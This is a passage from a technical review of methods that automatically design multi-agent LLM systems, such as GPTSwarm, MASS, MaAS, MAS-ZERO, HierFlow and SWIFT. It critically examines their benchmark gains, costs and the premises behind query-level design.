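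| WebShop | 0.519 | 0.533 | 0.607 | 0.564 | 0.560 |
| ALFWorld | 0.567 | 0.620 | 0.695 | 0.649 | 0.616 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.776 | 0.704 | 0.781 | 0.736 | 0.710 |
| M3ToolEval | 0.475 | 0.438 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 0.481 |
| TravelPlanner | 0.540 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.280 |
| PDDL | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.669 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| Average | 0.582 | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.607 | 0.553 |

Shang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 17.2% over the best hand-made agents. This figure averages the results for GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5. With GPT-4o alone, the gain is about 11%, or six points. The results have no margins of error, and the description of the experiments mentions no separate test problems, so some of the gain may come from selecting a candidate that scored well by chance.

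Random recombination of existing modules did about as well on average as the best hand-made agent, even though the table picks a different hand-made agent for each benchmark. The choice of modules therefore contributes a good deal before any clever search begins. (ADAS, run for the same number of iterations, averaged 0.539.)

Shang and colleagues conclude that recombination matters more than evolution, but this conclusion depends on TravelPlanner, where removing recombination lowers the score from 0.583 to 0.280. On the other five benchmarks, removing recombination lowers the score by 4.8 points on average, and removing evolution lowers it by 4.2. The search starts from a random combination of modules, and some published agents score zero on TravelPlanner. Perhaps the run without recombination started from a poor combination and could not swap in a good published module. The best TravelPlanner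 agent does use an existing planning module, from an agent called DEPS.

The new modules are less original than their descriptions suggest. The printed code for the WebShop module samples three answers, takes the most common one and refines it. It contains no tree, although the module supposedly combines tree-of-thoughts (a method that explores several branches of reasoning) with self-consistency and self-refinement. The new tool-use module for M3ToolEval also samples three answers and chooses among them by vote.

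AgentSquare cannot change how the modules fit together. A module can contain any code, so the reasoning module could in principle implement a debate. But the search cannot produce a design that runs two planners and compares their plans, or one that puts a critic between planning and reasoning, unless a language model happens to write that arrangement into a single module.

### GPTSwarm: learning which connections to keep

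Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, take the agents as given and search over the connections, or edges, between them. GPTSwarm gives each possible edge a probability $\theta_i$ instead of making a yes-or-no choice, and then adjusts the probabilities. The objective is

$$\arg\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{G \sim D_\theta}\left[u_\tau(G)\right],$$

where $u_\tau(G)$ is the score of graph $G$ on task $\tau$, and $D_\theta$ is the distribution of graphs that the probabilities produce. To draw a graph, the program goes through the edges in order and includes edge $i$ with probability $\theta_i$, skipping any edge that would close a loop.

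The program cannot differentiate the score directly, because the agents exchange text. It uses REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores of sampled graphs:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{G \sim D_\theta}\left[u_\tau(G)\right] \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{u}_\tau(G_i) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_i).$$

Here $M$ is the number of sampled graphs, $\hat{u}_\tau(G_i)$ is the measured score of graph $G_i$, and $p_\theta(G_i)$ is the probability of drawing it. Edges in high-scoring graphs become more likely, and edges in low-scoring graphs become less likely. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) uses the same objective and gradient.

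Take the solver, critic and judge again, with three possible edges and a starting probability of 0.5 for each. The program stores each probability as a number $\ell$, with $\theta = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, so that it can add or subtract freely without leaving the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $\ell$ is then $1 - \theta$ if the edge is present and $-\theta$ if it is absent, which here means $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. Suppose the program draws four graphs and runs each on one question:

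| Graph | Solver → critic | Solver → judge | Critic → judge | Score | Score minus 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | yes | no | no | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.6 |

The last column subtracts a constant, called a baseline, to make the updates less noisy. Zhuge and colleagues used 0.4 in one of their experiments. For the edge from solver to judge, the gradient is

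$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + (-0.4) \times (-0.5) + 0.6 \times 0.5\right) = 0.275.$$

With a learning rate of 0.4, $\ell$ rises from 0 to 0.11 and the probability rises from 50% to 52.7%. The same sum is 0.025 for solver to critic and −0.025 for critic to judge, so at the same learning rate those probabilities move to 50.25% and 49.75%.

The edge from critic to judge became less likely even though the only graph that contained it answered correctly. With a baseline of 0.75, the average score of the four graphs, it would have become more likely. The baseline does not change the average update over many samples, but it can reverse a single update. Differences in question difficulty add more noise, since a bad graph may be tested on an easy question. *GBC* (2026) criticises existing optimisers for relying on coarse signals of this kind, which do not show which agent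 or step helped. *The Society of HiveMind* (2025) found that learning the baseline made a similar search converge faster and gave better results.

GPTSwarm's search produces a list of probabilities. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), its released code draws a new graph from them each time it runs, so two queries may pass through different graphs, but only by chance. GPTSwarm is still a task-level method, and *AQA* (2024) contrasts it with a method that adapts the graph to each question.

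#### What the learned graphs achieved

In one experiment, Zhuge and colleagues combined honest agents with an equal number of agents told to lie, and had them answer MMLU questions by majority vote. After 200 updates with four graphs each, the search had cut off the liars well enough to bring accuracy back to about that of a single honest agent. Accuracy rose no higher, which they attribute to the honest agents all having the same prompt. Seven agents with different roles scored 2.1 ± 1.1 points above the single agent.

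The other main test used small crosswords and three agents that solve them in different ways. Ten updates raised the share of correct words from 46.5% to 57.5%. Random graphs with about the same number of edges reached 51.0%, and Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the gain does not come just from having more connections. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference of 6.5 points is about the size of its standard error and the search used the same 20 puzzles for training and testing. The score also counts only the best solution the agents return, which a deployed system could not pick out without knowing the answers.

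Zhuge and colleagues then kept the learned connections and tuned the prompts by adding worked examples where they helped. This raised the crossword score from 57.5% to 66.8%, almost as large a gain as the edge search had produced.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to edge search. In *Multi-Agent Design*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran GPTSwarm with Gemini 1.5 Pro and got 76.0% on MATH and 85.0% on HumanEval, compared with 77.3% and 86.0% for CoT-SC with nine samples. They observe that edge search is better at making a fully connected graph more efficient than at making it more accurate. GPTSwarm's baseline scores in other papers need some care, though, because the training budget varies. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) allowed it 40 to 80 queries with 20 graphs per update, which is only two to four updates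 if each graph used one query.

GPTSwarm cannot add an agent that the developer did not supply, and its edge search does not change the prompts. The graphs have no loops, so agents can revise a draft repeatedly until it passes a test only if the loop sits inside a single node. The edges also have no conditions, so a graph cannot express some rules that a program can, such as calling the judge only when the critic objects.

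### MASS: prompts first, then topology

MASS, a method by Zhou and colleagues, searches over both prompts and topology in three stages. Its search space consists of a few standard blocks: parallel agents whose answers the system aggregates, rounds of reflection, rounds of debate and, for some tasks, a summariser or a tool that runs code.

1. **Prompts of single blocks.** A prompt optimiser called MIPRO first improves the prompt of a single agent, by trying different instructions and worked examples. It then does the same for the smallest version of each block, such as two solvers and one debater. The search records how much each block improves on the single agent.
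2. **Topology.** The search draws ten combinations of blocks, with at most ten agents each, and keeps the one with the best validation score. Blocks that helped more in the previous stage are more likely to be included. The weighting is steep: a block that scored 10% above the single agent gets about seven times the weight of one that only matched it.
3. **Prompts of the whole workflow.** MIPRO tunes all the prompts of the winning design together, since each agent now has to work with the output of the others.

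MASS always arranges its blocks in the same order (summarise, reflect, debate, aggregate) and varies only the number of each. For maths problems, aggregation, reflection and debate have five settings each, so the space has at most 125 topologies. Zhou and colleagues say that the choice of blocks matters much more than their order, but the fixed order rules out designs in which agents debate first and then reflect on the outcome. Debate is also all-to-all, so MASS cannot find the sparse graphs that GPTSwarm searches for.

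With Gemini 1.5 Pro, MASS averaged 78.8% over eight benchmarks, compared with 70.3% for debate, the best hand-designed system. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, the MASS search cost $5.09, about the same as the ADAS search.

#### Did prompts or topology bring the gain?

Zhou and colleagues measured the score after each stage. The table shows four of the eight benchmarks and the average of all eight. The averages were recalculated from the individual scores because the printed ones are off by up to half a point.

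| Design (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | MATH | DROP | HotpotQA | MBPP | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, original prompt | 62.3 | 71.7 | 57.0 | 68.8 | 63.5 |
| Single agent, optimised prompt | 79.3 | 77.5 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Best single block, optimised prompts | 80.0 | 86.5 | 62.5 | 80.3 | 74.2 |
| Best topology | 83.0 | 86.8 | 65.2 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Best topology, prompts tuned together | 84.7 | 90.5 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 78.8 |

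Prompts probably contributed more than topology on average, but the experiment cannot settle it. Of the 15 points gained, steps that change only the prompts add about 6, and the step that changes only the topology adds about 3. The step to the third row adds the remaining 6 or so. Zhou and colleagues call it block-level prompt optimisation, but it also adds agents or tools, because it replaces the single agent with the best block for each task. Prompts therefore account for about 12 points if they get credit for that whole step, as its name suggests, and about 6 if they get none. Topology accounts for between 3 and 9.

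The results are clearer on individual benchmarks. On MATH, a better prompt for a single agent accounted for 17 of the 22 points gained. The final design has nine parallel agents with no reflection or debate, which is essentially CoT-SC with better prompts. CoT-SC with nine samples and an ordinary prompt scored 77.3%, so the better prompts seem to add about 7 points with the same structure. On DROP, the final design is a vote among five agents.

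On MBPP, by contrast, optimising the single agent's prompt lowered the score slightly, and adding a block raised it by 13 points. The final design runs the code and revises it for up to four rounds, which probably explains most of the gain, as it did for AFlow's MBPP workflow.

The test sets had only 100 or 200 problems each, so differences of two or three points on one benchmark mean little. Zhou and colleagues also tried the topology search without optimising prompts first, but only on HotpotQA, where it did worse. Running that version on all eight benchmarks would have separated the effect of prompt optimisation from that of topology search much better.

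### How agents get their roles

Modules and edges don't specify each agent's role. The simplest way to assign one is to write it into the prompt as free text, as in MetaGPT's prompts for the product manager and the engineer. A search can then edit this text like any other part of the prompt, as MASS does when it rewrites the instructions of a reflector or debater. Free text can make a role very specific to the task, but the set of possible texts is unlimited, and a search can test only a few of them.

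Choosing roles from a fixed pool limits the search to a finite number of teams and excludes any role the pool's author left out. For the MMLU experiment with seven agents, Zhuge and colleagues drew roles at random from a list of 20, including botanist, sommelier, pilot and cybersecurity expert. That list allows 77,520 different teams of seven, but GPTSwarm only learned how to connect the agents it had and did not search among the possible teams. It isn't clear that role names matter much, since *The Society of HiveMind* reports similar results after replacing roles such as "mathematician" with nonsense such as "blue banana".

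Another option is for a meta-agent to write the roles. In AutoAgents, the method of Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *AutoAgents*, three agents with hand-written prompts draft a team for the job:

- The planner proposes a list of agents and a plan that assigns each step to one or more of them. For every agent it writes a prompt (with a profile, a goal and constraints), a description and some suggestions, and it picks tools from a fixed set.
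- The agent observer checks that each agent's specification is complete and suits the job, and looks for redundant or missing roles.
- The plan observer checks that every step has an agent and that the steps together are enough to finish the job.

The planner revises the team and the plan over several rounds of comments from observers. For a novel about an AI waking up, it produced a story planner, a researcher, a character developer and a writer. The observers judge only whether the team looks sensible. No one tests the team on problems with known answers before it starts work, so a plausible but useless role can pass every check.

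Evolutionary methods generate varied agents instead of planning a team from scratch. *EvoAgent* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends a single existing agent into a multi-agent system. It starts a population with that agent, then applies mutation (changing an agent's settings), crossover (combining the settings of several agents) and selection to get a set of different agents. The developer does not have to name any roles, but does need a working agent to start from.

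*EvoMAS* (2026) applies the same idea to whole systems. Each mutation changes only one kind of component, such as the prompts, models, tools or topology, so that any change in the score can be traced to it. A crossover takes the entire topology from one parent and combines the prompts, models and tools of both. Roles and connections can therefore change within one search, whereas GPTSwarm's edge search keeps the roles fixed.

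Once the roles are fixed, it makes no difference to deployment who wrote them. AutoAgents generates a new team for each task instead of fixing the roles, so it needs no validation set.

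## The case for a new design for each query

Like AutoAgents, several later methods wait for the query before they settle the design. They choose more of it at that point, including the operators, the connections between agents or the code. The argument for waiting has three premises:

1. Queries within one task differ in what they need.
2. No frozen design suits them all.
3. Developers often lack the labelled examples that a search needs.

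If all three hold, the system should get its design when the query arrives.

*Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* supports the first premise with examples of queries that differ in difficulty and in the kind of work they require. A maths benchmark may mix simple arithmetic, which a single LLM call can handle, with abstract algebra, which may need many calls. GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, mixes questions that require a web search with questions about an attached file, and a workflow built for web searches may be useless for reading files.

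The second premise is less secure, because a frozen program with branches could send file questions one way and web questions another. Defenders of query-level design must therefore argue more narrowly that searches such as AFlow's rarely find good branches. This is plausible, because these searches usually score designs on average accuracy alone, so a design gets no credit for using fewer calls on easy queries.

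For the third premise, *MAS-ZERO* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that real applications often lack a labelled validation set, and that a design tuned on one may not generalise. But this premise supports only methods that use no labels. Some query-level methods train on labelled problems, so the case for them depends on the first two premises.

### Training first, then adapting to each query

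MaAS, the method in the supernet paper, trains a small neural network called a controller to assemble workflows from ready-made operators. These include a direct answer, chain-of-thought, CoT-SC, refinement and ReAct, a loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. A workflow has up to four layers. In each layer, the controller scores every operator based on the query and the operators in earlier layers. It then adds operators, starting with the highest-scoring, until their scores total more than 0.3. One of the operators, early exit, ends the workflow.

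For example, one test question asks how many zeros 42! (42 factorial) ends with. In the first layer, the direct answer scored 0.23 and ReAct scored 0.21, so the controller selected both. In the second layer, the early exit scored 0.47 and the workflow ended. For a question about the expected value of the larger of two dice, the controller selected ReAct, then refinement, and exited at the third layer.

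The controller learns a probability distribution over workflows $G$ for each query $q$. The objective is

$$\max_{P(G \mid q)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a) \sim D,\; G \sim P(G \mid q)}\left[U(G; q, a) - \lambda \, C(G; q)\right],$$

where $D$ is a set of training problems with known answers $a$, $U$ measures how well the workflow answers, $C$ is its cost in tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters.

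During training, MaAS draws four workflows for each problem, runs them, and gives workflow $k$ the weight

$$m_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i} - \lambda \, \frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i},$$

where $p_k$ measures how well workflow $k$ answered. The controller then shifts probability towards workflows with high weights. Since $\lambda$ is at most 0.01, cost acts mainly as a tiebreaker. If two of the four workflows answer correctly, each gets about 0.5 for accuracy and loses less than 0.01 for cost. Even so, removing the cost term raised the cost per query by 37% on HumanEval and 49% on MATH, with almost no change in accuracy.

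With GPT-4o-mini, MaAS averaged 83.6% on five maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 82.3% for AFlow and 78.9% for CoT-SC. On GAIA it scored 20.7%, compared with 8.0% for AFlow. The GAIA result supports the second premise less strongly than this gap suggests, because GPTSwarm and AgentSquare, which like AFlow optimise one design per task, scored 16.3% each. About two thirds of the gap between MaAS and AFlow therefore has a cause other than freezing the design.

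MaAS also improves its operators before deployment. A language model reads the results of training runs and suggests changes, such as adding a debater or rewriting a prompt. Without these changes, accuracy on MATH fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Without the early exit, accuracy fell only to 51.5% but the cost per query rose by 21%, so the early exit mostly saved money. The biggest gain in accuracy came from improving the operators, a step that is the same for every query.

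Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Codebook Agent*, adapt only the topology. On most benchmarks their team consists of several identical agents, for example four maths solvers, plus one that gives the final answer. For each benchmark, they ran 50 training problems under six fixed topologies: fully connected, a chain, a star and three random graphs. This gave 300 records of whether the answer was right and how many tokens the run used. From these records they trained three small networks:

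- The first compresses the topologies that led to correct answers into a codebook with 16 entries.
- The second reads a new query and predicts which entries suit it.
- The third estimates the accuracy and token use of the five most promising entries, and the system runs the one with the best trade-off.

Codebook Agent chooses a topology in 2.4 milliseconds without calling a language model. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 84.6% on six maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 81.6% for MaAS and 80.8% for AFlow, although each configuration had only one run. It also used 22% to 33% fewer tokens than an earlier type of query-level method that generates a graph step by step and scores candidates by their number of connections. Yu and colleagues found that this number is a bad guide to token use. Sparse graphs tended to use more tokens, because agents with less input from others wrote longer answers.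 On MATH, the chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as the fully connected graph.

Yu and colleagues also argue that only a few topologies are worth considering, because the codebook never used more than six of its 64 entries. But the training records contain only six topologies, so the network had at most six graphs to encode. It would have used no more entries even if hundreds of other graphs worked just as well.

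The comparison with fixed topologies is more informative. The best fixed topology came within 1.4 points of every generated one, and on MATH the fully connected graph scored higher than all the generated ones. The best fixed topology varied by benchmark, with the star doing best on HumanEval and the chain on MMLU. This is a good reason to choose a topology for each task, but it doesn't show whether each query needs its own.

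MaAS and Codebook Agent can choose a design for a new query, but they do so using preferences learned from earlier queries. Yu and colleagues trained a separate system for each benchmark, and they repeated the procedure of 300 logged runs when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with the open model Qwen-3-8B. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HierFlow*, criticise AFlow and MaAS because both need a training set and may do worse on problems unlike those in it.

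### Designing from scratch for one query

MAS-ZERO, the method of Ke and colleagues, needs no training set. It works on one query at a time:

1. The system runs four standard designs (chain-of-thought, CoT-SC, self-refinement and debate) and keeps their answers as candidates.
2. A meta-agent splits the query into subtasks and assigns one or more of the standard designs to each. It can change settings such as the number of debate rounds, but it cannot invent new designs.
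3. The system runs this workflow and adds its answer to the candidates.
4. The meta-agent reads the intermediate outputs. It checks whether each part of the workflow can solve its subtask, and whether the subtasks cover everything in the query. An agent can also report that its subtask is too hard.
5. The meta-agent revises the workflow, with its earlier attempts and comments in the prompt. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until there are five new answers.
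6. The meta-agent ranks all nine candidates by how often each answer occurs, discards invalid ones and picks a final answer.

For one maths problem, the meta-agent settled on four subtasks. It used chain-of-thought for the first two, CoT-SC with five samples for the third, and a two-round debate between a "math professor" and a "graduate teacher" for the last.

Ke and colleagues tested MAS-ZERO on GPQA and on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems from 2024. The table gives the average of the two scores, in percent.

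| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-SC with nine samples | 30.0 | 40.2 | 33.0 |
| MaAS | 27.9 | 38.7 | 33.9 |
| AFlow | 33.9 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| MAS-ZERO | 42.0 | 45.0 | 40.5 |

The AIME24 test set has only 24 questions. With GPT-4o, MAS-ZERO solved three more of them than AFlow, and those three questions account for 6.3 points of its 8.1-point lead. AFlow had six AIME24 questions for validation, far fewer than in its own paper. The comparison is a fair test when labels are scarce, as the third premise assumes, but it provides little evidence about a frozen design found through a proper search.

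The gains were larger on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, where MAS-ZERO with GPT-4o fixed 25.8% and AFlow fixed 16.3%. The meta-agent did not have to pick an answer on this benchmark because, Ke and colleagues say, the compiler determines which answers are correct. If this means that MAS-ZERO used the benchmark's own tests to select among its candidates, it had several scored attempts at each bug, and the comparison with AFlow was unfair.

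MAS-ZERO had a smaller lead over simple designs when the agents were stronger. With o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, it averaged 83.4% on AIME24 and GPQA, while debate averaged 82.2% and CoT-SC 76.4%. With a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, it averaged 37.3% on two sets of research questions, and debate averaged 37.2%.

HierFlow, by Li and colleagues, also starts from the query alone, but it searches over the code for each subtask as well as the breakdown into subtasks. A language model proposes three breakdowns, each a graph of the dependencies between subtasks, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The score combines a language model's ratings with a measure of how tangled the dependencies are. The system then works through the subtasks in order of dependency, first attempting each one directly.

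If a direct attempt looks doubtful, the system searches for a better workflow for that subtask, with a small tree search modelled on AFlow's. To decide when to search, it calculates

$$Z = \log(27 - M) \cdot U,$$

where 27 is the approximate number of workflows the search could reach, $M$ is the number tried so far, and $U$ is the model's uncertainty about its own assessment of the attempt, based on the probabilities of the words it wrote. The search runs if $Z$ is above 4. In practice $U$ decides, because the first factor barely changes over the few workflows that the system has time to try.

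A language model also revises the breakdown if at least half of the workflows for a subtask crash or their scores vary too much. It can add, remove or reconnect subtasks, but it has to keep those already finished. On MATH, accuracy was 53.7% with these revisions and 50.6% when the system kept its first breakdown.

With GPT-4o-mini, HierFlow averaged 78.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for MaAS, 77.0% for AFlow and 73.7% for CoT-SC with five samples. HierFlow scored highest on all five, though its lead over MaAS on GSM8K and MBPP was smaller than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues also report that its performance does not drop on a new dataset, as expected of a method with no training set.

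### Changing the design while the work is under way

MAS-ZERO runs each workflow from start to finish before revising it. This may not be possible for long jobs, because what the later steps require often becomes clear only after the earlier ones are done. *EvoMAS* (the May 2026 paper on execution-time workflows, not the evolutionary method of the same name from February 2026) describes a system that therefore builds a new workflow for every step.

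At each step, a planner chooses the next subtask, a trained network called the adapter selects agents for it, and an evaluator judges the result. The system records the plan, the findings so far and the evaluator's comments in a structured summary, which the adapter reads before the next step. One GAIA question asks how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the distance from the Earth to the Moon at its closest. The system used one workflow to look up Kipchoge's pace, another to find the distance and a third to calculate the answer.

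The adapter arranges agents in up to three layers, and each agent reads all the outputs of the previous layer. The smaller version chooses from four agents: a direct answer, web search, a vote and early exit. The larger version adds a web browser, self-refinement and an agent that generates several answers. The adapter learns from whether the final answer was right, using REINFORCE, which GPTSwarm uses for its edges. EvoMAS therefore needs labelled training tasks too, and it trained on about 80% of the tasks in each benchmark.

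The comparison used GAIA, HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions) and DeepResearcher, a set of research questions. The larger version of EvoMAS averaged 65.0%, compared with 34.8% for MaAS and 22.1% for AFlow. These averages rest on very few tasks. The HLE and DeepResearcher test sets had ten each, and the GAIA percentages fit 9 and 14 tasks, which gives these counts:

| Tasks solved | GAIA level 1 (of 9) | GAIA level 2 (of 14) | HLE (of 10) | DeepResearcher (of 10) | Total (of 43) |
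|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| AFlow | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| MaAS | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| EvoMAS, four agents | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| EvoMAS, seven agents | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 27 |

The difference between 27 and 14 tasks is too large to be due to chance, but it may not come from rebuilding the workflow. The version with four agents solved only four more tasks than MaAS, and adding three more agents, including a web browser, raised the total by another nine. The evaluator can also search the web extensively to check facts. Adding the planner, evaluator and summary raised success on GAIA and HLE even when the workflow stayed fixed, so some of the gain comes from keeping good notes.

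LATTE, the method of Mieczkowski and colleagues, requires no training and changes its plan during the work. A lead agent draws up a graph of subtasks, and four workers carry them out. Workers can add subtasks they discover and claim any whose prerequisites are finished. The lead reassigned stalled work in 36% of runs and ordered a check in 19%.

This method scored highest in the comparison where MetaGPT's pipeline averaged 33.9%. The table adds the costs and the results for each job, all averaged over Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In the second column, the lead plans the work the same way, but the plan is then fixed.

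| | LATTE | Same team, fixed plan | MetaGPT's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 96% | 88% | 75% |
| Debugging | 100% | 44% | 32% |
| Library extension | 40% | 40% | 6% |
| Tokens per run | 148,000 | 297,000 | 397,000 |
| Minutes per run | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |

The fixed-plan column measures adaptation most fairly, because MetaGPT also differs from LATTE in its roles and documents. Most of the benefit came from debugging, where fixing one fault can expose another. On the library extension, changing the plan saved only tokens and time.

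Teams with no set structure averaged 74% accuracy, not reliably below LATTE's 80%, but used 419,000 tokens. With these models, a bad fixed structure was therefore worse than none, and LATTE's graph helped mainly by stopping agents from duplicating and overwriting each other's work. Mieczkowski and colleagues did not test an agent working alone, and they acknowledge that the overhead of planning may outweigh its benefits on simple jobs.

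### Paying for the design on every query

Critics object to the running cost of query-level design, which is much higher for some of these methods than for others. The table compares three of them on the same MATH problems with GPT-4o-mini. The per-query costs for AFlow and MaAS are the supernet paper's totals for the test set divided by the number of queries.

| Method | Cost before deployment | Cost per query | Accuracy |
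|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | $22.50 | 0.34 cents | 51.3% |
| MaAS | $3.38 | 0.09 cents | 51.8% |
| HierFlow | none | 2.0 cents | 53.7% |

MaAS is cheaper than AFlow both before and after deployment. Its controller costs almost nothing to run, and its workflows are shorter. Its exact costs are doubtful because the reported figures don't fit the token prices that fit every other method in that comparison, $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, MaAS would cost 0.15 cents per query and $1.89 to train. With either set of figures, the cost objection does not hold for methods that only select from ready-made parts.

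It has more force against HierFlow, which costs about six times as much per query as AFlow and takes over four minutes to answer. Let $C_0$ again be the one-off cost of the search, $c_f$ the cost per query of the frozen design it finds, and $c_q$ the cost per query of designing anew. The frozen design is cheaper overall once the number of queries exceeds

$$n = \frac{C_0}{c_q - c_f} = \frac{22.50}{0.0200 - 0.0034} \approx 1{,}400.$$

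HierFlow was also more accurate than AFlow, by 2.3 points on MATH in Li and colleagues' own comparison, so each extra correct answer costs about 73 cents. That is worth paying when errors are expensive and the user can wait four minutes, but HierFlow is unsuitable for a busy chat service.

Ke and colleagues report that MAS-ZERO was usually cheaper than AFlow, MaAS and ADAS for the accuracy it achieved. But their figures include the cost of the search, spread over a few dozen to a few hundred test questions. The same comparison over 100,000 queries could easily favour the frozen designs.

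Designing in advance also lets a developer use an expensive model as the designer and a cheap one as the executor, as in the AFlow experiments. The expensive model is then needed only during design, whereas a system like MAS-ZERO runs its meta-agent for every query and needs a capable model in that role. Smaller models such as GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen2.5-7B often wrote code that did not run when Ke and colleagues tried them as the meta-agent. With o3-mini as the meta-agent and GPT-4o as the executor, MAS-ZERO averaged 48.4%. A single chain-of-thought call to o3-mini averaged 71.1%, so a developer who can afford o3-mini for every query would do better to have it answer directly.

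### Choosing an answer without labels

A search before deployment can reject a bad design because the validation answers expose it. A system that designs for one new query has no such answers, so a language model has to judge whether the design worked. Ke and colleagues measured how much depends on this judgment by removing parts of MAS-ZERO. The scores are averages for AIME24 and GPQA with GPT-4o:

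| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single chain-of-thought call | 27.1 |
| Last designed workflow only, with no final selection | 20.3 |
| Selection among the five designed workflows | 30.5 |
| Selection among the four standard designs | 34.4 |
| Full MAS-ZERO: selection among all nine | 42.0 |

After five rounds of design and criticism, the final workflow did worse than a single model call. The custom workflows were useful mainly as a source of extra candidate answers. Choosing among answers from standard designs alone did slightly better than AFlow. The full system beat that simpler version by 7.6 points, so the custom workflows do contribute something. But the full system chooses from nine answers rather than four, and Ke and colleagues did not test whether five more runs of the standard designs would have done as well.

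The MAS-ZERO paper also reports that the system would score nearly 95% on GPQA if it always recognised a correct answer among its nine candidates. The paper presents this as a sign of how much scores could gain from better selection, but GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so nine random guesses would include the right answer $1 - 0.75^9 \approx 92\%$ of the time. The figure therefore shows almost nothing about the quality of the designs.

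Selecting among candidate answers was harder on research questions. On Frames, a set of questions that require several web pages, MAS-ZERO scored 65.2%, while debate, one of its candidate designs, scored 70.5%. Ke and colleagues suspect that answers based on retrieved pages look convincing even when they are wrong. HierFlow has a similar weakness. It checks whether each workflow crashes by running it on made-up inputs, but relies on a language model to judge the quality of the results. Critics have also found faults in MaAS and MAS-ZERO that are relevant to the case for a single agent.

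The problem is smaller when the environment provides a way to check the work, which it seldom does for legal or medical questions. Changing the plan helped most in the debugging job, where LATTE's agents could run the tests and keep working until the tests passed.

The shortage of labels that motivates query-level design also makes it hard to know whether the method is working. A developer with no labelled examples cannot run AFlow, and also cannot check whether MAS-ZERO does better than debate on the problems at hand. MAS-ZERO beat debate on AIME24 but lost to it on Frames.

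## The case for transferring structure from other tasks

A developer with no labelled examples for a new task could reuse workflow structures found by searches on other tasks. Du and colleagues observe that the best workflows for maths consistently sample several solutions and then check them or vote, while the best workflows for code run the program and retry when a test fails. If searches keep finding the same few structures, most of the computation in each new search goes to rediscovering them. Learning the structures once and then writing a workflow for each new task without another search would take less computation.

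*Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overlap among the most successful workflows for coding, maths and reasoning questions. Steps that analyse a problem from several angles or merge several answers appeared in all three domains.

Some of this convergence may come from the search methods. AFlow's ready-made operators and instructions steer its meta-agent towards voting and code testing. Searches that start with the same operators and instructions will tend to produce similar workflows, even if other structures would work better. In that case, a borrowed workflow can still be useful, but the convergence is weak evidence that these structures are the best.

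### SWIFT: a new workflow from old searches

SWIFT, the method of Du and colleagues, learns from the records of earlier AFlow searches:

1. For each old task, a language model receives the best workflow, the weakest one that still got some answers right, and one that scored zero, along with their error logs.
2. The model compares them and writes two kinds of guidance. Design rules describe which operators to combine and in what order. Output contracts specify the exact form in which a step must return its answer.
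3. For a new task, the system assembles one prompt from the list of operators, the rules, the contracts, the best workflows for other tasks and a brief description of the new task.
4. GPT-4o-mini reads this prompt and writes a complete workflow in a single pass.

Output contracts address format mismatches between steps, a problem separate from reasoning. If one step returns "The answer is 42" and the next expects "42", the workflow can fail even though the answer is correct. Running the workflow on validation problems, as AFlow does, would expose this failure. SWIFT does not run its workflow before deployment, so it needs the formatting rules in advance.

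To test the method on a benchmark, Du and colleagues withheld all of that benchmark's problems, error logs and workflows. For GSM8K, SWIFT wrote a workflow that solves the problem three times, uses the Ensemble operator to pick one solution and extracts the final number. For HumanEval, it wrote one that generates a program, tests it, analyses any failure and repairs the program. If the repaired program also fails, the workflow generates a new one.

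With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, SWIFT averaged 85.34% on five maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 82.25% for AFlow and 83.59% for MaAS. Each SWIFT workflow cost about $0.004 to design, while AFlow's search on MATH cost $22.50.

SWIFT probably matches AFlow rather than beating it, though matching a full search for less than a cent is still a strong result. Du and colleagues copied the baseline scores from the MaAS paper, where AFlow did worse than in other tests. On the four benchmarks that the AFlow paper also covers, SWIFT and AFlow each average 82.0% in their own papers. Wang and colleagues ran AFlow with the same executor and got 82.1%.

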